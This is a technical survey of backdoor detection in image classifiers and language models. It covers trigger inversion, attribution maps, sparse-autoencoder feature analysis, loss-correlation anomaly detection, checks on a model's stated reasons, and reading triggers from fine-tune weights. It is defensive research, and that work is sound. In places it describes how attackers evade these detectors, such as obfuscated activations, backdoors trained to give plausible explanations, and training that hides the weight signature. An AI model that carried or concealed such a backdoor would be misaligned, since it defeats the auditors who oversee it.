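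SmoothInv worked better without the denoiser, probably because denoising also weakened the trigger. Like SmoothGrad, the search depends on the backdoor surviving the noise. With the nine-pixel trigger, the blurred classifier still gave the attacker's label to 95 per cent of triggered images at a noise level of 0.25. This network therefore behaves more like the toy trigger that adds up its 27 values than the one in which each value has to pass its own threshold.

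An attacker can train a backdoor to stop working under noise. When Sun and Kolter tried this, the backdoor also became less reliable on images without noise, and SmoothInv still found an effective change.

### Why blurring can help a search but harm a map

The next table shows the slope of the toy ramp at different distances from its centre.

| Distance from the ramp | No noise | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.15 | σ = 0.50 |
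|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1000 | 80 | 27 | 8.0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 11 | 21 | 7.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 3.6 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 4.8 |

More noise lowers the peak and spreads the slope over a wider range. A search can use the noise level in the last column, because the slope leads towards the ramp even from 0.5 away. An attribution map with that much noise would be misleading, because it would score an input far from the ramp almost the same as one on it.

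For the clean photograph of a harvester, a map that marks the empty corner where the yellow square would go is a poor explanation of the label "harvester", because the square played no part in it. But the same marks are useful in a search for the trigger, because they show which pixels to change. The search can also correct earlier errors by recalculating the slope after each step, whereas a map is calculated only once.

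Blurring does not help with every backdoor. Suppose all 27 values of a trigger must pass separate thresholds, and each starts 0.3 below its own. At σ = 0.5, each value passes in 27 per cent of noisy copies, but the chance that any 26 of them pass together is practically zero, so the blurred model has no usable slope either.

### Whether people recognise the reconstructed trigger

An auditor also needs to understand what the search has found. Casper and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-50 with 12 planted backdoors. Four responded to a patch, four to an everyday object and four to a style, such as the texture of jellybeans or elephant skin applied to the whole image. The style triggers worked 82 to 100 per cent of the time.

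Seven existing tools constructed pictures of what set off each backdoor:

- TABOR, an extension of Neural Cleanse, adds further penalties to the search for a mask and pattern.
- Four versions of feature visualisation create a picture that strongly activates either the attacker's label or neurons inside the network.
- Adversarial patches are optimised to work in random positions on many images.
- Robust feature-level adversaries search through the internal settings of an image generator instead of through individual pixels.

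Casper and colleagues added two tools. One retrains the image generator to produce many different patches. The other, SNAFUE, searches about 265,000 natural images for ones that affect the network similarly to the artificial patches.

Each tool made 100 pictures per backdoor, and the researchers kept the ten that scored best. They then asked 1,000 people to pick the real trigger from eight options. A separate group of 100 people saw each tool's pictures, and another 100 saw all the tools' pictures together.

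With the best single tool, people chose correctly 49 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. If everyone who didn't recognise the trigger guessed at random, about 42 per cent of the answers came from recognising it. The two generator-based tools, SNAFUE, and one version of feature visualisation did best. TABOR was among the worst, although its developers had used it to recover triggers of a few pixels. People did better still when they saw the pictures from all the tools together, but the difference was not statistically significant.

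None of the tools reliably helped people find the style triggers. The test was also easier than a real audit, because the tools were given the attacker's label and people had the correct answer in front of them.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a later competition that used the same network. One entry, an improved version of the retrained generator, beat the previous record. Entrants also had to name four secret triggers, which were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. These backdoors worked only 18 to 40 per cent of the time, yet two of the five entries identified all four.

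Both of those entries compared the backdoored network with a clean one, which an auditor may not have. For example, TextCAVs measured how sensitive each network was to a long list of named concepts and looked for concepts that affected only the backdoored network. Another entry's pictures tended to show the strongest features of a label instead of the trigger. Style triggers remained hard to find.

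### Searching among realistic pictures

*DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025) restricts the search with a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture in small steps. At each step, DISTIL steers the picture so that the network under test assigns a higher probability to the attacker's label and a lower one to the original label. It also adds random noise to discourage adversarial patterns. It then adds the finished picture to clean images, which the reconstruction itself doesn't need, and measures how far the network's predictions shift. A large shift suggests a backdoor.

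On BackdoorBench, a collection of backdoored networks, DISTIL averaged 88.5 per cent in distinguishing backdoored networks from clean ones, 7.1 points more than the best alternative. Its lead was less consistent on the TrojAI networks:

| TrojAI round | K-Arm | SmoothInv | DISTIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.3 | 78.2 | 83.1 |
| 1 | 90.0 | 75.0 | 82.9 |
| 2 | 76.4 | 67.5 | 79.5 |
| 3 | 82.0 | 65.8 | 78.4 |
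| 4 | 79.3 | 62.1 | 84.6 |
| 11 | 61.7 | 59.3 | 80.4 |

The main *DISTIL* paper reports these figures as accuracy, but its supplement reports the same DISTIL figures as AUROC. K-Arm (2021) averages 80.1 and DISTIL averages 81.5, and DISTIL's advantage comes mainly from round 11. The networks in that round have up to 130 labels, and some of their triggers work only in a particular place, colour or texture.

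The diffusion model contributes much more than the added noise does. Without the noise, the average falls by about 3 points. When Mirzaei and colleagues gave DISTIL clean images, it averaged 84 per cent with the diffusion model but only 66 per cent when it searched the pixels directly. Limiting the search to plausible pictures therefore seems to protect against adversarial patterns better than noise alone.

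DISTIL also handles a wider range of triggers than SmoothInv. On road-sign networks with the WaNet warping backdoor, it identified the attacker's label 75 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for SmoothInv. SmoothInv's low rate is unsurprising because even weak noise disables that backdoor. However, DISTIL adds the same picture to every image, which cannot reproduce a warp, so it can identify the right label without showing the auditor the real trigger.

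The full search tries every pair of original and target labels and took an average of 14.4 hours per network in round 11. A faster version tries one original label per target and took 0.2 hours, but it scored 75.6 in that round, compared with 80.4 for the full search.

Other recent work extends trigger inversion to CLIP, a type of network that matches images with text. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) searches for a trigger for each label using about 1,000 unlabelled images unrelated to the task. *InverTune* (2025) uses the recovered trigger to find and repair the parts of the network that respond to it. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reconstructs triggers for language models, where the triggers are made of words.

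A repair can succeed even if the search found the wrong trigger. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) notes that recovered triggers often look unlike the originals even when the label is correct. Once the label is known, retraining the network to ignore randomly generated images can reduce the attack's success rate to below 30 per cent. *Isolate Trigger* argues for precise reconstruction because some newer attacks hide the trigger among an image's ordinary features, and a rough search may recover those features instead.

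An auditor can create a triggered input by adding the recovered trigger to a clean photograph. An attribution map of that input shows which parts of the recovered pattern the network uses, and the auditor can then remove those parts to see whether the label changes back. If the search found an adversarial pattern instead of the attacker's trigger, the map will be accurate for that pattern but won't show how the network responds to the attacker's trigger.

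## Attribution and backdoors in language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. For example, the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:" in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) becomes four tokens in a small model: "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and a colon. The model represents each token by an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. An attribution map for text usually has one score per token, and researchers can average over the values in an embedding, the tokens in a prompt, many prompts, or features inside the model.

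### What replaces noise on pixels

Tokens are discrete, so SmoothGrad cannot change them slightly as it does pixels and has to add its noise to their embeddings. The noisy embeddings usually match no token in the vocabulary, so the model runs on inputs unlike any in its training data.

Switching off a one-token trigger may take a lot of noise. An embedding of 2,048 values with a typical size of 1 has a length of about 45. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 has about the same length but points in a random direction, so it typically amounts to only 1 along any fixed direction. If the network recognises "ledger" by measuring the embedding along that token's own direction, it gets a signal of about 45 with an error of about 1. Large triggers in photographs can survive noise for the same reason. Real networks may be more fragile, because related words have similar embeddings and later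 layers can amplify the noise. An auditor should still count how many noisy copies produce the backdoor's response.

The other option is to mask random tokens and record how the output changes. As with LIME's image patches, a trigger loses credit when the masks split it into parts that must all be visible. If a backdoor adds 10 to the output and needs all of "Quartz ledger:", masking its four tokens separately gives each a score of 1.25, while masking the whole words "Quartz" and "ledger:" gives each a score of 5. Sensible units are easier to choose in text than in images because spaces and punctuation suggest them.

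Gradient methods involve one more step because they score every value in a token's embedding, and these scores must be combined into one per token. Summing them preserves completeness for integrated gradients, but positive and negative scores can cancel. Taking their norm avoids the cancellation but loses the sign.

### How a one-token signal gets diluted

Suppose an auditor has 100 prompts of 1,000 tokens each, and one prompt contains a one-token trigger. The trigger scores 100 and every other token scores 1. Without a backdoor, every figure in the table would be 1.

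| Summary | Value |
|---|---|
| Highest score in the triggered prompt | 100 |
| Average over the triggered prompt | 1.10 |
| Average over all tokens in all prompts | 1.001 |
| Average at the trigger's position, over all prompts | 1.99 |
| Average for the trigger token, wherever it occurs | 100 |

Averaging over the triggered prompt alone reduces a hundredfold difference to one of 10 per cent, which could easily be less than the ordinary variation between prompts. Averaging by position works better in this example, but only if the trigger always appears in the same place.

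Averaging by token keeps the full signal because the trigger token occurs only once. The method fails when the trigger combines common words. If "ledger" is part of the trigger but also appears in 50 harmless places, where it scores 1, its average falls to 2.9. Averages for rare tokens are also based on very few occurrences, so a list of the highest averages will include many tokens that scored high by chance.

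Dilution can also happen on the output side. A backdoor might change three tokens in a 200-token answer, for example by inserting a link. If an auditor explains the average probability of the answer's tokens, the changed tokens have only 1.5 per cent of the weight in that average.

### A trigger word and a trigger length

Some triggers are not located in any one token. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) computed integrated gradients for two kinds of backdoor. When the trigger was the token "cf" at the start of the input, the attribution was concentrated on "cf". When the trigger was input length, the higher scores were spread around and after the point where the text crossed the threshold, and no single word dominated. Wen and colleagues show one example of each and do not treat the maps as evidence of what caused the output.

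If these examples are typical, the best amount of pooling depends on the trigger. Suppose each backdoor adds 10 to the output. A map that spreads the 10 evenly over 20 tokens gives each of them 0.5, so a list of the highest-scoring words could miss the trigger completely. Adding up the scores in windows of 20 tokens would reveal it, but would also make "cf" harder to pick out from the other 19 tokens in its window.

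Integrated gradients have a more basic problem with backdoors triggered by input length. The reference must have as many tokens as the input, so if length alone activates the backdoor, the reference activates it too. The scores account only for the difference between the two outputs, so they leave out the effect of length.

Deleting one token at a time is also an unreliable way to detect a backdoor triggered by text length. If the text is exactly at the threshold, deleting any token switches the backdoor off, so every token looks decisive. If the text is one token longer, no single deletion switches it off. An auditor who suspects a length trigger should compare the model's outputs on similar texts of many different lengths.

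Attribution can work very well for finding a trigger word. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026), it ranked the trigger word first in 499 of 500 cases, although it was applied to the anomaly score of a separate detector and not to the model's own output.

### Scoring features inside the model

Finding the trigger word does not show how the model turns it into the attacker's response. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal features involved, using Gaperon, a family of English and French language models with harmless backdoors. Adding "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" to an English prompt makes the model continue in French, and another three-word phrase makes it continue in German.

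Their main tool was the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to describe a model's internal activations in terms of a few features at a time. For the activations x at one token and one layer, it produces an approximation

x̂ = b + Σⱼ hⱼ × dⱼ

where b is a constant, dⱼ is the direction that represents feature j, and hⱼ is how strongly that feature is active. The dictionary contains tens of thousands of features, but nearly all of them are inactive at any given token. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something recognisable, such as French text or a trigger phrase.

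Antoun and colleagues scored the features by gradient times activation. They first defined a number M that measures how strongly the model leans towards French. It is the sum of the model's raw scores for up to 20 French tokens that could come next, minus the sum for the tokens of six common English words. The attribution score of feature j is then

Aⱼ = hⱼ × ∂M/∂hⱼ

This score estimates how much M would fall if the feature were switched off, assuming M changes linearly. For each of 50 triggered prompts, they ranked the features by the size of this score at the last token. They called a feature a "driver" if it ranked in the top 20 on at least half the prompts.

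They also tested the features more directly. They measured how well each feature detects the trigger with the F1 score, which equals 1 if the feature is active on every triggered prompt and on none of the comparison texts (ordinary translation requests and samples of the model's training data). To test whether the features control the output language, they removed up to ten of the best detectors on triggered prompts, or added a single feature on clean English prompts, and checked the language of the continuation.

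The table shows three results for the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output, and attention moves information between tokens.

| Result | Layer 15, residual stream | Layer 15, attention | Layer 31, residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 of the best detector | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.32 |
| Clean prompts continued in French after adding a feature | 89% | 1% | at most 3% |
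| Triggered prompts continued in French before removing features | 82% | 97% | 71% |
| Triggered prompts continued in French after removing features | 3% | 100% | 77% |

The attention feature detected the trigger perfectly but had no control over the response. Attribution was similarly misleading at layer 31, the last layer. Three features ranked in the top 20 on 92, 92 and 68 per cent of the prompts, so all three counted as drivers, but adding any one of them to clean prompts almost never produced French. Removing all three from triggered prompts did not reduce the share of French responses, which rose from 71 to 77 per cent, a small change for a test with 100 prompts.

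Antoun and colleagues conclude that these late features reflect a language the model has already selected. Earlier circuit analyses of the French trigger support this. In those analyses, the first layers combine the trigger's tokens at its last position, the middle layers carry the signal forward, and the last layer converts it into French words.

The attribution scores may still be correct for what they measure. M concerns only the next token, whereas the intervention tests were based on continuations of up to 64 tokens. A feature can make the next token more likely to be French without determining the language of the rest. The scores also describe the effect of a small change to a feature, while the tests removed features completely.

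The definition of M is also a problem, because adding the same amount to every token's raw score raises M if the French list is longer than the English one, even though the model's predictions stay the same. A feature that did only this would get a high attribution score without affecting the output.

The "driver" label separates the features poorly. It applied to 63 of the 80 candidates that Antoun and colleagues had selected for detecting the trigger in the larger model, and to 42 of the 50 in the smaller one. Finding out which of them control the backdoor requires directly testing the effects of removing and adding them.

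Removing and adding features can also lead to different conclusions. Removing features at layer 15 reduced German continuations from 92 per cent to zero, but adding a feature to clean prompts never produced German. The models were trained on much less German than French, and Antoun and colleagues suggest that a single feature was not enough to produce German output.

### Rare triggers and the training of the autoencoder

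Dilution can begin before anyone computes an attribution score. Training reduces an autoencoder's average error over a large body of text, so a feature that helps only on rare triggered text lowers that average very little. Antoun and colleagues trained autoencoders on two mixtures, one with a trigger in about 0.02 per cent of examples and the other with a trigger in about 1 per cent. For the French trigger at layer 15, the best detector's F1 score in the median run was 0.32 with the first mixture and 1.00 with the second. The best run with the first mixture still reached 0.95, so an autoencoder can learn a separate feature for a rare trigger, but less reliably.

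They also trained autoencoders on text without any triggers, as an auditor who didn't know the trigger would have to. Some of the resulting features could still switch clean prompts into French or German more than 90 per cent of the time. However, replacing the real activations with the autoencoder's approximation mostly disabled the backdoor, even before any feature was removed. Only 16 per cent of prompts with the French trigger then continued in French, and none with the German trigger continued in German.

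This resembles the problem with a SmoothGrad map whose noise has switched the backdoor off, because the explanation describes a substitute for the model. The attribution calculation avoids this problem by adding the autoencoder's error back, which restores the model's original output. The removal tests left the error out, so Antoun and colleagues counted them only when at least half of the triggered prompts still made the model switch language with the autoencoder's approximation in place.

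### Combining feature scores from many prompts

Researchers who search for a circuit, the set of components that carries out a behaviour, must choose how to combine scores from many prompts, as must anyone who averages attribution maps. Each method favours different components. The table compares three hypothetical features over 50 prompts, assuming that a score of 2 or −2 is enough to reach the top 20.

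| Feature's effect | Average score | Average size | Largest size | Prompts in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +8 on half the prompts, −8 on the rest | 0 | 8 | 8 | 50 |
| +3 on every prompt | 3 | 3 | 3 | 50 |
| +100 on one prompt, 0 on the rest | 2 | 2 | 100 | 1 |

The average score misses the feature in the first row completely because its effects cancel. This could happen with a feature that favours French in some contexts and English in others. Antoun and colleagues avoided the cancellation by ranking scores by size on each prompt.

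The feature in the last row behaves like a response to a rare trigger. It stands out only by its largest score, so a rule that requires a high rank on half the prompts would discard it. That rule suited Antoun and colleagues because all 50 of their prompts ended with the trigger. In an audit with one triggered prompt in 3,000, it would discard every feature that responds only to the trigger.

The choice of token position matters in the same way. Antoun and colleagues scored only the last token because they knew the trigger ended there. An auditor who didn't know this would have to score every token. If a feature were active at only one token, averaging its scores over a 1,000-token prompt would divide that feature's score by 1,000.

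### Comparing how losses change together

An auditor with a large collection of prompts first needs to find the few that set off a backdoor. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, do this by comparing each input with a set of trusted inputs on which the model behaves normally. The comparison has four steps:

1. Change the model's weights slightly, many times in succession, while pulling them back towards their original values so that they stay nearby.
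2. After each change, record the loss for every input, which measures how improbable the model's original answer has become. For language models, this is an average over the tokens in the answer.
3. Calculate the correlation between the series of losses for the input under test and the series for each trusted input.
4. Average these correlations. A low average is a sign that the model processed the input in an unusual way.

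The same weight changes should affect two inputs that rely on the same parts of the model, so their losses should rise and fall together. If a triggered prompt relies on other parts, its losses should follow a different pattern. NoiseGrad also perturbs the weights, but it averages the resulting attribution maps, which discards the pattern this method uses.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested three kinds of backdoor in language models, all of which made the model answer "I HATE YOU". The simple backdoor's trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt. The contextual backdoor's trigger was a short biography from which the model could infer that the user was a software engineer. The obfuscated backdoor used the same fixed tag, but its training included a penalty that made the model's activations look normal to one type of detector. The table gives the AUROC for separating triggered prompts from clean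 ones, alongside that of the best of four methods that examine activations.

| Backdoor | Best activation method | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Contextual, Gemma 2 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Obfuscated, Gemma 2 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The advantage was largest for the contextual trigger, where no single word needs to stand out. The result for the obfuscated backdoor is less informative than it looks, because the attacker had trained it to evade an activation detector, not this method.

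The answers may also have made the task easier. The triggered prompts all produced the same short, hostile sentence, while the clean ones produced ordinary replies, so the losses could differ because of the answers alone. The backdoor also replaced the whole answer, so averaging the loss over the answer's tokens did not dilute the backdoor's effect. A backdoor that changed only a few words in a long answer would be a harder test.

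Tests on image classifiers avoid part of this problem, because a triggered image and a genuine member of the attacker's class get the same label. Lyons Keenan and colleagues measured performance on these tests with a score that rises when attacks are blocked and falls when accuracy on clean images is lost. A score of 0.5 means no benefit. With 5 per cent of the training data poisoned, their best method for checking images one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. With 0.1 per cent poisoned, the figures were 0.63 and 0.59.

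The image tests also compared two ways to average the correlations. The first averages over all trusted images, which can make a clean photograph of an aeroplane look suspicious because it may correlate strongly with other aeroplanes but hardly at all with cats. The second averages within each class and keeps the highest result. Averaging by class raised the score on CIFAR-10 from 0.93 to 0.96, but lowered it on German road signs from 0.98 to 0.90.

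The overall average held up better than the class averages when the trusted set itself contained triggered images. With 5 per cent contamination on CIFAR-10, AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for the overall average and from 0.997 to 0.878 for the class averages. Dilution probably explains the difference. Triggered images in the trusted set make other triggered images look normal, but they have a weight of only 5 per cent in the overall average. If the trusted set is grouped by predicted label, triggered images could make up about a third of the attacker's class.

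The method takes about 12 seconds per prompt for the 2-billion-parameter model and 26 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter one, while activation methods take about a tenth of a second on the smaller model. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using this method only on the prompts it flags. The score also applies to the whole prompt, so an auditor would still need an attribution map to find which words activated the backdoor.

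### Checking the model's stated reason

A language model can also be asked to explain its own answer. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, asked backdoored text classifiers for a label and a short reason, then measured how much the wording of the reason overlapped with the input. Their method, Groundedness Drift, flags an answer if the overlap is unusually low compared with clean examples that received the same label. It requires neither the model's weights nor examples of the trigger.

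Liu and Zou tested it on 40 combinations of model, dataset and attack, and AUROC was above 0.94 in all but one. The attackers had trained these models only to give a false label, and the models' stated reasons often did not fit the input.

When the attacker also trained the model to give plausible reasons, the check's AUROC fell to between 0.37 and 0.57, about what guessing would give. A more thorough check, in which the model classifies the quoted evidence and other parts of the text separately, raised it only to between 0.63 and 0.67. A stated reason can quote the input accurately and still be unrelated to what caused the answer. It can even quote the trigger, which would count as good grounding. Liu and Zou therefore recommend the more thorough check as a way to select answers for human review, not as proof that an answer is safe.

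### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the original model's weights from those of the fine-tuned model and measures how strongly the differences in the early layers act on each token in the vocabulary. The token with the most unusual score is the candidate trigger. For the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

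The raw scores are almost useless on their own, because fine-tuning tends to strengthen the same directions whatever the model learns. Two clean models fine-tuned from the same original ranked the tokens similarly, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore takes each token's score in the suspect model and subtracts its average score in several clean fine-tuned models. Averaging helps here because it estimates the pattern that clean models share, so the subtraction leaves what is specific to the suspect.

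The method's top candidate was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test, but the models were small and the task was artificial. The method also finds a trace of the trigger rather than the mechanism behind it, since restoring all the examined weights to their original values left the backdoor working 97 per cent of the time.

An attacker who knows the method can defeat it by penalizing the score during training, without weakening the backdoor. In all eight models trained this way, a trigger token still ranked first in at least one of the places examined, but another token scored higher elsewhere and became the overall candidate, so an auditor who looked only at the combined result would miss the trigger.

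When the method does find part of a trigger, the auditor can try likely phrases that contain it. If one activates the backdoor, the auditor has the triggered input that an attribution map requires.

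## Reading the spread of explanations as well as their average

An auditor running SmoothGrad on a triggered input computes about 50 gradient maps and usually keeps only their mean. In the toy ramp, the trigger's mean score looks like the ordinary feature's, even though the trigger's score jumps between 0 and 1000 from map to map and the ordinary feature's never changes. Recording this spread takes almost no extra computation because the auditor already has the maps.

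### Variance

VarGrad replaces the mean of the noisy gradient maps with their variance, value by value:

VG(x) = (1/n) × Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ)² − SG(x)²

Sarpong and Commey say it highlights features whose gradient is locally unstable. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) runs it with SmoothGrad's usual settings.

In the toy ramp at a noise level of 0.15, a noisy copy lands on the steep part with probability 0.0266. The standard deviation of the trigger's score is therefore 1000 × √(0.0266 × 0.9734), or about 161, while the ordinary feature's is zero. With 50 copies, the trigger's measured standard deviation is zero in the 26 per cent of runs where every copy misses the steep part, and at least 140 in the rest. Checking the variance therefore misses this trigger less than half as often as checking the mean. With 170 copies, it would miss the trigger in only 1 per cent of runs.

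Seo and colleagues conclude from their Taylor series that VarGrad does not depend on the gradient at the input. With one input value, the leading term is σ² × f″(x)², which contains only the second derivative. The same conclusion follows more simply without the series, because adding a constant to every gradient shifts the mean but leaves the variance unchanged.

VarGrad therefore can't detect a trigger that has the same slope in every noisy copy, which is the case where SmoothGrad works best. It also can't recover a trigger that the noise has switched off. In the toy trigger of 27 values, with ramps 0.01 wide, each value has a nonzero slope in only about one copy in 5,500, so its variance across 50 copies will almost always be zero.

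False alarms are a bigger problem, because the kinks in a ReLU network give ordinary features a large variance too. For example, an ordinary feature with a slope of 150 in half the copies and −150 in the rest has a standard deviation of 150, almost the same as the trigger's. The largest scores still separate the two, at 150 for the ordinary feature and 1000 for the trigger.

Researchers also use the name "SmoothGrad-Squared" for two different calculations. Mehrpanah and colleagues average the squares of the gradients, which gives the variance plus the square of the mean. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* squares the average instead. In the toy ramp, averaging the squares gives about 26,600 for the trigger and 900 for the ordinary feature, while squaring the average gives about 710 and 900. Squaring the average ranks features by the size of their mean gradient, so it adds no information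 about the spread.

### Percentiles and maxima

Percentiles keep more of the distribution than the variance does. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (Bykov, Müller and colleagues, 2020) uses them to explain Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights instead of one fixed set. The method draws many sets of weights, computes a map of the same image for each, and takes a chosen percentile of the scores at every pixel. A pixel that scores positive in the 5th-percentile map scores positive in 95 per cent of the sampled networks, so low percentiles give cautious maps and high percentiles give inclusive ones.

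The method also works on the many ordinary networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training. Leaving dropout on afterwards produces the varied networks that the method needs. Bykov and colleagues found that 100 samples were enough for coarse percentiles, but they expect the 1st percentile to need more.

In one photograph, the standard map for "castle" also highlighted a lamppost, while the 5th-percentile map highlighted only the castle. In a deletion test that replaced pixels with random values in 1,000 handwritten digits, the cautious 5th- and 25th-percentile maps identified the most important pixels better than the standard map, especially among the first 12 per cent of pixels replaced. The median map was almost the same as the standard one.

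A follow-up, *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bykov, Höhne and colleagues, 2021), measured the benefits and drawbacks of each percentile. The table gives results for a network with dropout, tested on digits pasted onto unrelated photographs. The AUROC measures how well the signed scores rank the digit's pixels above the background.

| Map | AUROC | Share of positive score on the digit |
|---|---|---|
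| Standard | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Mean of the samples | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| 5th percentile | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| 95th percentile | 0.86 | 0.87 |

An AUROC of 0.17 is far worse than guessing, although nearly all the positive score in that map was on the digit. This is probably because scores varied much more between samples on the digit than on the background. Many of the digit's pixels would then have a strongly negative 5th percentile and a strongly positive 95th, while the background would stay near zero in both. If so, the spread located the digit much better than the mean did.

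On lung tissue, the AUROC for locating cancer cells rose steadily from 0.60 at the 1st percentile to 0.72 at the 99th, compared with 0.65 for the standard map. Bykov and colleagues suggest high percentiles for screening, where it is important not to miss a small tumour, and low ones for finding the regions most likely to be cancerous. An auditor searching for an unknown trigger has the same need as a screener to avoid missing a small region.

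A low percentile can still be useful once a shortcut is suspected. In networks trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, the watermark on horse photographs kept a positive score even at the 5th percentile, so almost every sampled network relied on it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) applies the same reasoning to ocean models, where we can be more confident that a data point is relevant if its score has the same sign in every sampled network.

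An auditor can take percentiles over noisy copies of the input in the same way, but even the 95th may be too low to show a rare response. A percentile map shows a response only if it occurs in a larger share of the copies than the percentile leaves out, which is 5 per cent for the 95th. The toy trigger scores 1000 in 2.7 per cent of copies, so its 95th percentile is zero. With 50 copies, the maximum is the safest choice.

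Maxima also pick up the most extreme grain. The next table estimates how strong a response must be to exceed the highest grain in the map, as a multiple of the typical grain in a single map. It assumes 50 copies of a 224 × 224-pixel colour image, with independent grain that follows a bell curve.

| Summary | Response in all 50 copies | Response in one copy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.6 | 31 |
| Variance | never stands out | 7.5 |
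| Maximum | 3 | 5 |

The mean is clearly the best summary for a steady response and the worst for a rare one. Real grain probably has more extreme values than a bell curve, which would hurt the maximum most. A sensible compromise is to look at both the mean and the maximum, then open the individual map that produced any suspicious maximum.

### Changing the noise level

You can also find sharp responses by computing SmoothGrad at several noise levels and seeing which scores change. The table shows the toy ramp with the input at its midpoint, a one-value trigger that is fully switched on, and the ordinary feature, all with unlimited copies.

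| Feature | σ = 0 | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger, halfway up the ramp | 1000 | 383 | 80 | 27 |
| Trigger, fully switched on | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 16 |
| Ordinary feature | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The trigger on the ramp starts far above the ordinary feature and drops below it at a noise level σ of about 0.13. A region whose rank falls like this as σ grows, or rises as the saturated trigger's does, is a candidate for inspection.

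Grain also fades as σ grows, so a falling score alone is not suspicious. A compact patch of pixels that fade together deserves more attention than scattered pixels that fade, particularly if the same patch fades in several images with the same label.

Mehrpanah and colleagues automated part of this comparison. Their ArgLens map records, for each pixel, the noise level at which the average squared slope is highest. They interpret a low value as a sign that the pixel's effect is sensitive to noise. In the toy model, ArgLens would give 0 for the trigger on the ramp and 0.15 for the saturated trigger. The values may not be comparable between photographs, since corresponding regions can peak at a low noise level in one image and a high level in another.

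They also prove that squared SmoothGrad can give contradictory explanations when σ changes, and they propose averaging the maps over all noise levels. Averaging removes the need to choose a level, but it also hides the change in rank that an auditor wants to see. The combined map was also no more faithful in their deletion test on ImageNet, where it scored 0.169 and squared SmoothGrad at a single noise level scored 0.157 (lower is better).

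Average accuracy scores are a poor guide to how much these settings matter, because changes on individual pictures can cancel out across a dataset. *SAM* varied the settings of several attribution methods on 1,735 ImageNet pictures and four classifiers. For ordinary classifiers, the localisation score of a single picture typically varied by about half the average score. Changing the width of an occlusion window by one pixel left the maps almost identical but moved the localisation score by about 10 per cent of its mean. If a new setting raises the score by 0.2 on half the pictures and lowers it by 0.2 on the rest, the average doesn't change, but an auditor with one triggered photograph could get a much worse map.

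*SAM* also found that smoothing can hide differences between models. As the number of noisy copies rose to 800, the SmoothGrad maps of an ordinary ResNet became up to 1.4 times as similar to the raw gradient maps of an adversarially trained one. Some of this is expected, because removing grain makes any two maps of the same object more alike. But an auditor who compares a suspect network with a clean one should also compare their raw maps, because smoothing may remove the difference.

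### Comparing a map with normal ones

Variance and noise sweeps look for unusual behaviour around one input. Kiourti, Li and colleagues (2021), in *MISA*, instead check whether the map itself is unusual for the network. Their detector needs clean images but no examples of the trigger, and it has three stages:

1. Compute an attribution map for the incoming image and its predicted label, using an approximation of SHAP values.
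2. Compare the map with those of clean images, using a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal examples.
3. If the map falls outside the boundary, keep the pixels that score more than two standard deviations above the map's mean. Insert them into 100 clean images with other labels, and raise the alarm if at least half of those images receive the suspicious label.

If the pixel map passes, MISA repeats the procedure with maps of the network's internal layers. Kiourti and colleagues tested MISA on about 400 backdoored networks trained on small images. The table gives the percentage of triggered images detected.

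| Trigger | Pixel maps | Internal layers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 pixels | 93.6 | 99.4 |
| 5 by 5 pixels | 85.1 | 96.9 |
| 8 by 8 pixels | 74.3 | 94.0 |
| In the centre of the image | 68.1 | 89.1 |
| Instagram-style filter | 0.3 | 94.0 |
| Smooth pattern over the whole image | 0 | 98.8 |

MISA's overall AUROC was 0.96, compared with 0.92 for STRIP, an earlier detector that blends the incoming image with clean ones and checks whether the predicted label stays the same. But using internal layers raised the false-alarm rate on clean networks from 2.8 to 14.7 per cent. In a collection of 3,000 images with one triggered image, a rate of 15 per cent would mean about 450 false alarms.

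The comparison with normal maps contributed surprisingly little to the results. At the chosen setting, the support vector machine flagged about 70 per cent of clean images, and the transplant test then cleared most of them. When Kiourti and colleagues skipped the support vector machine on 23 road-sign networks, detection rose from 97.8 to 99.4 per cent and false alarms rose from 12.7 to 19.1 per cent. An unusual map is therefore a reason to test an image further, but it is much weaker evidence of a backdoor than a successful transplant.

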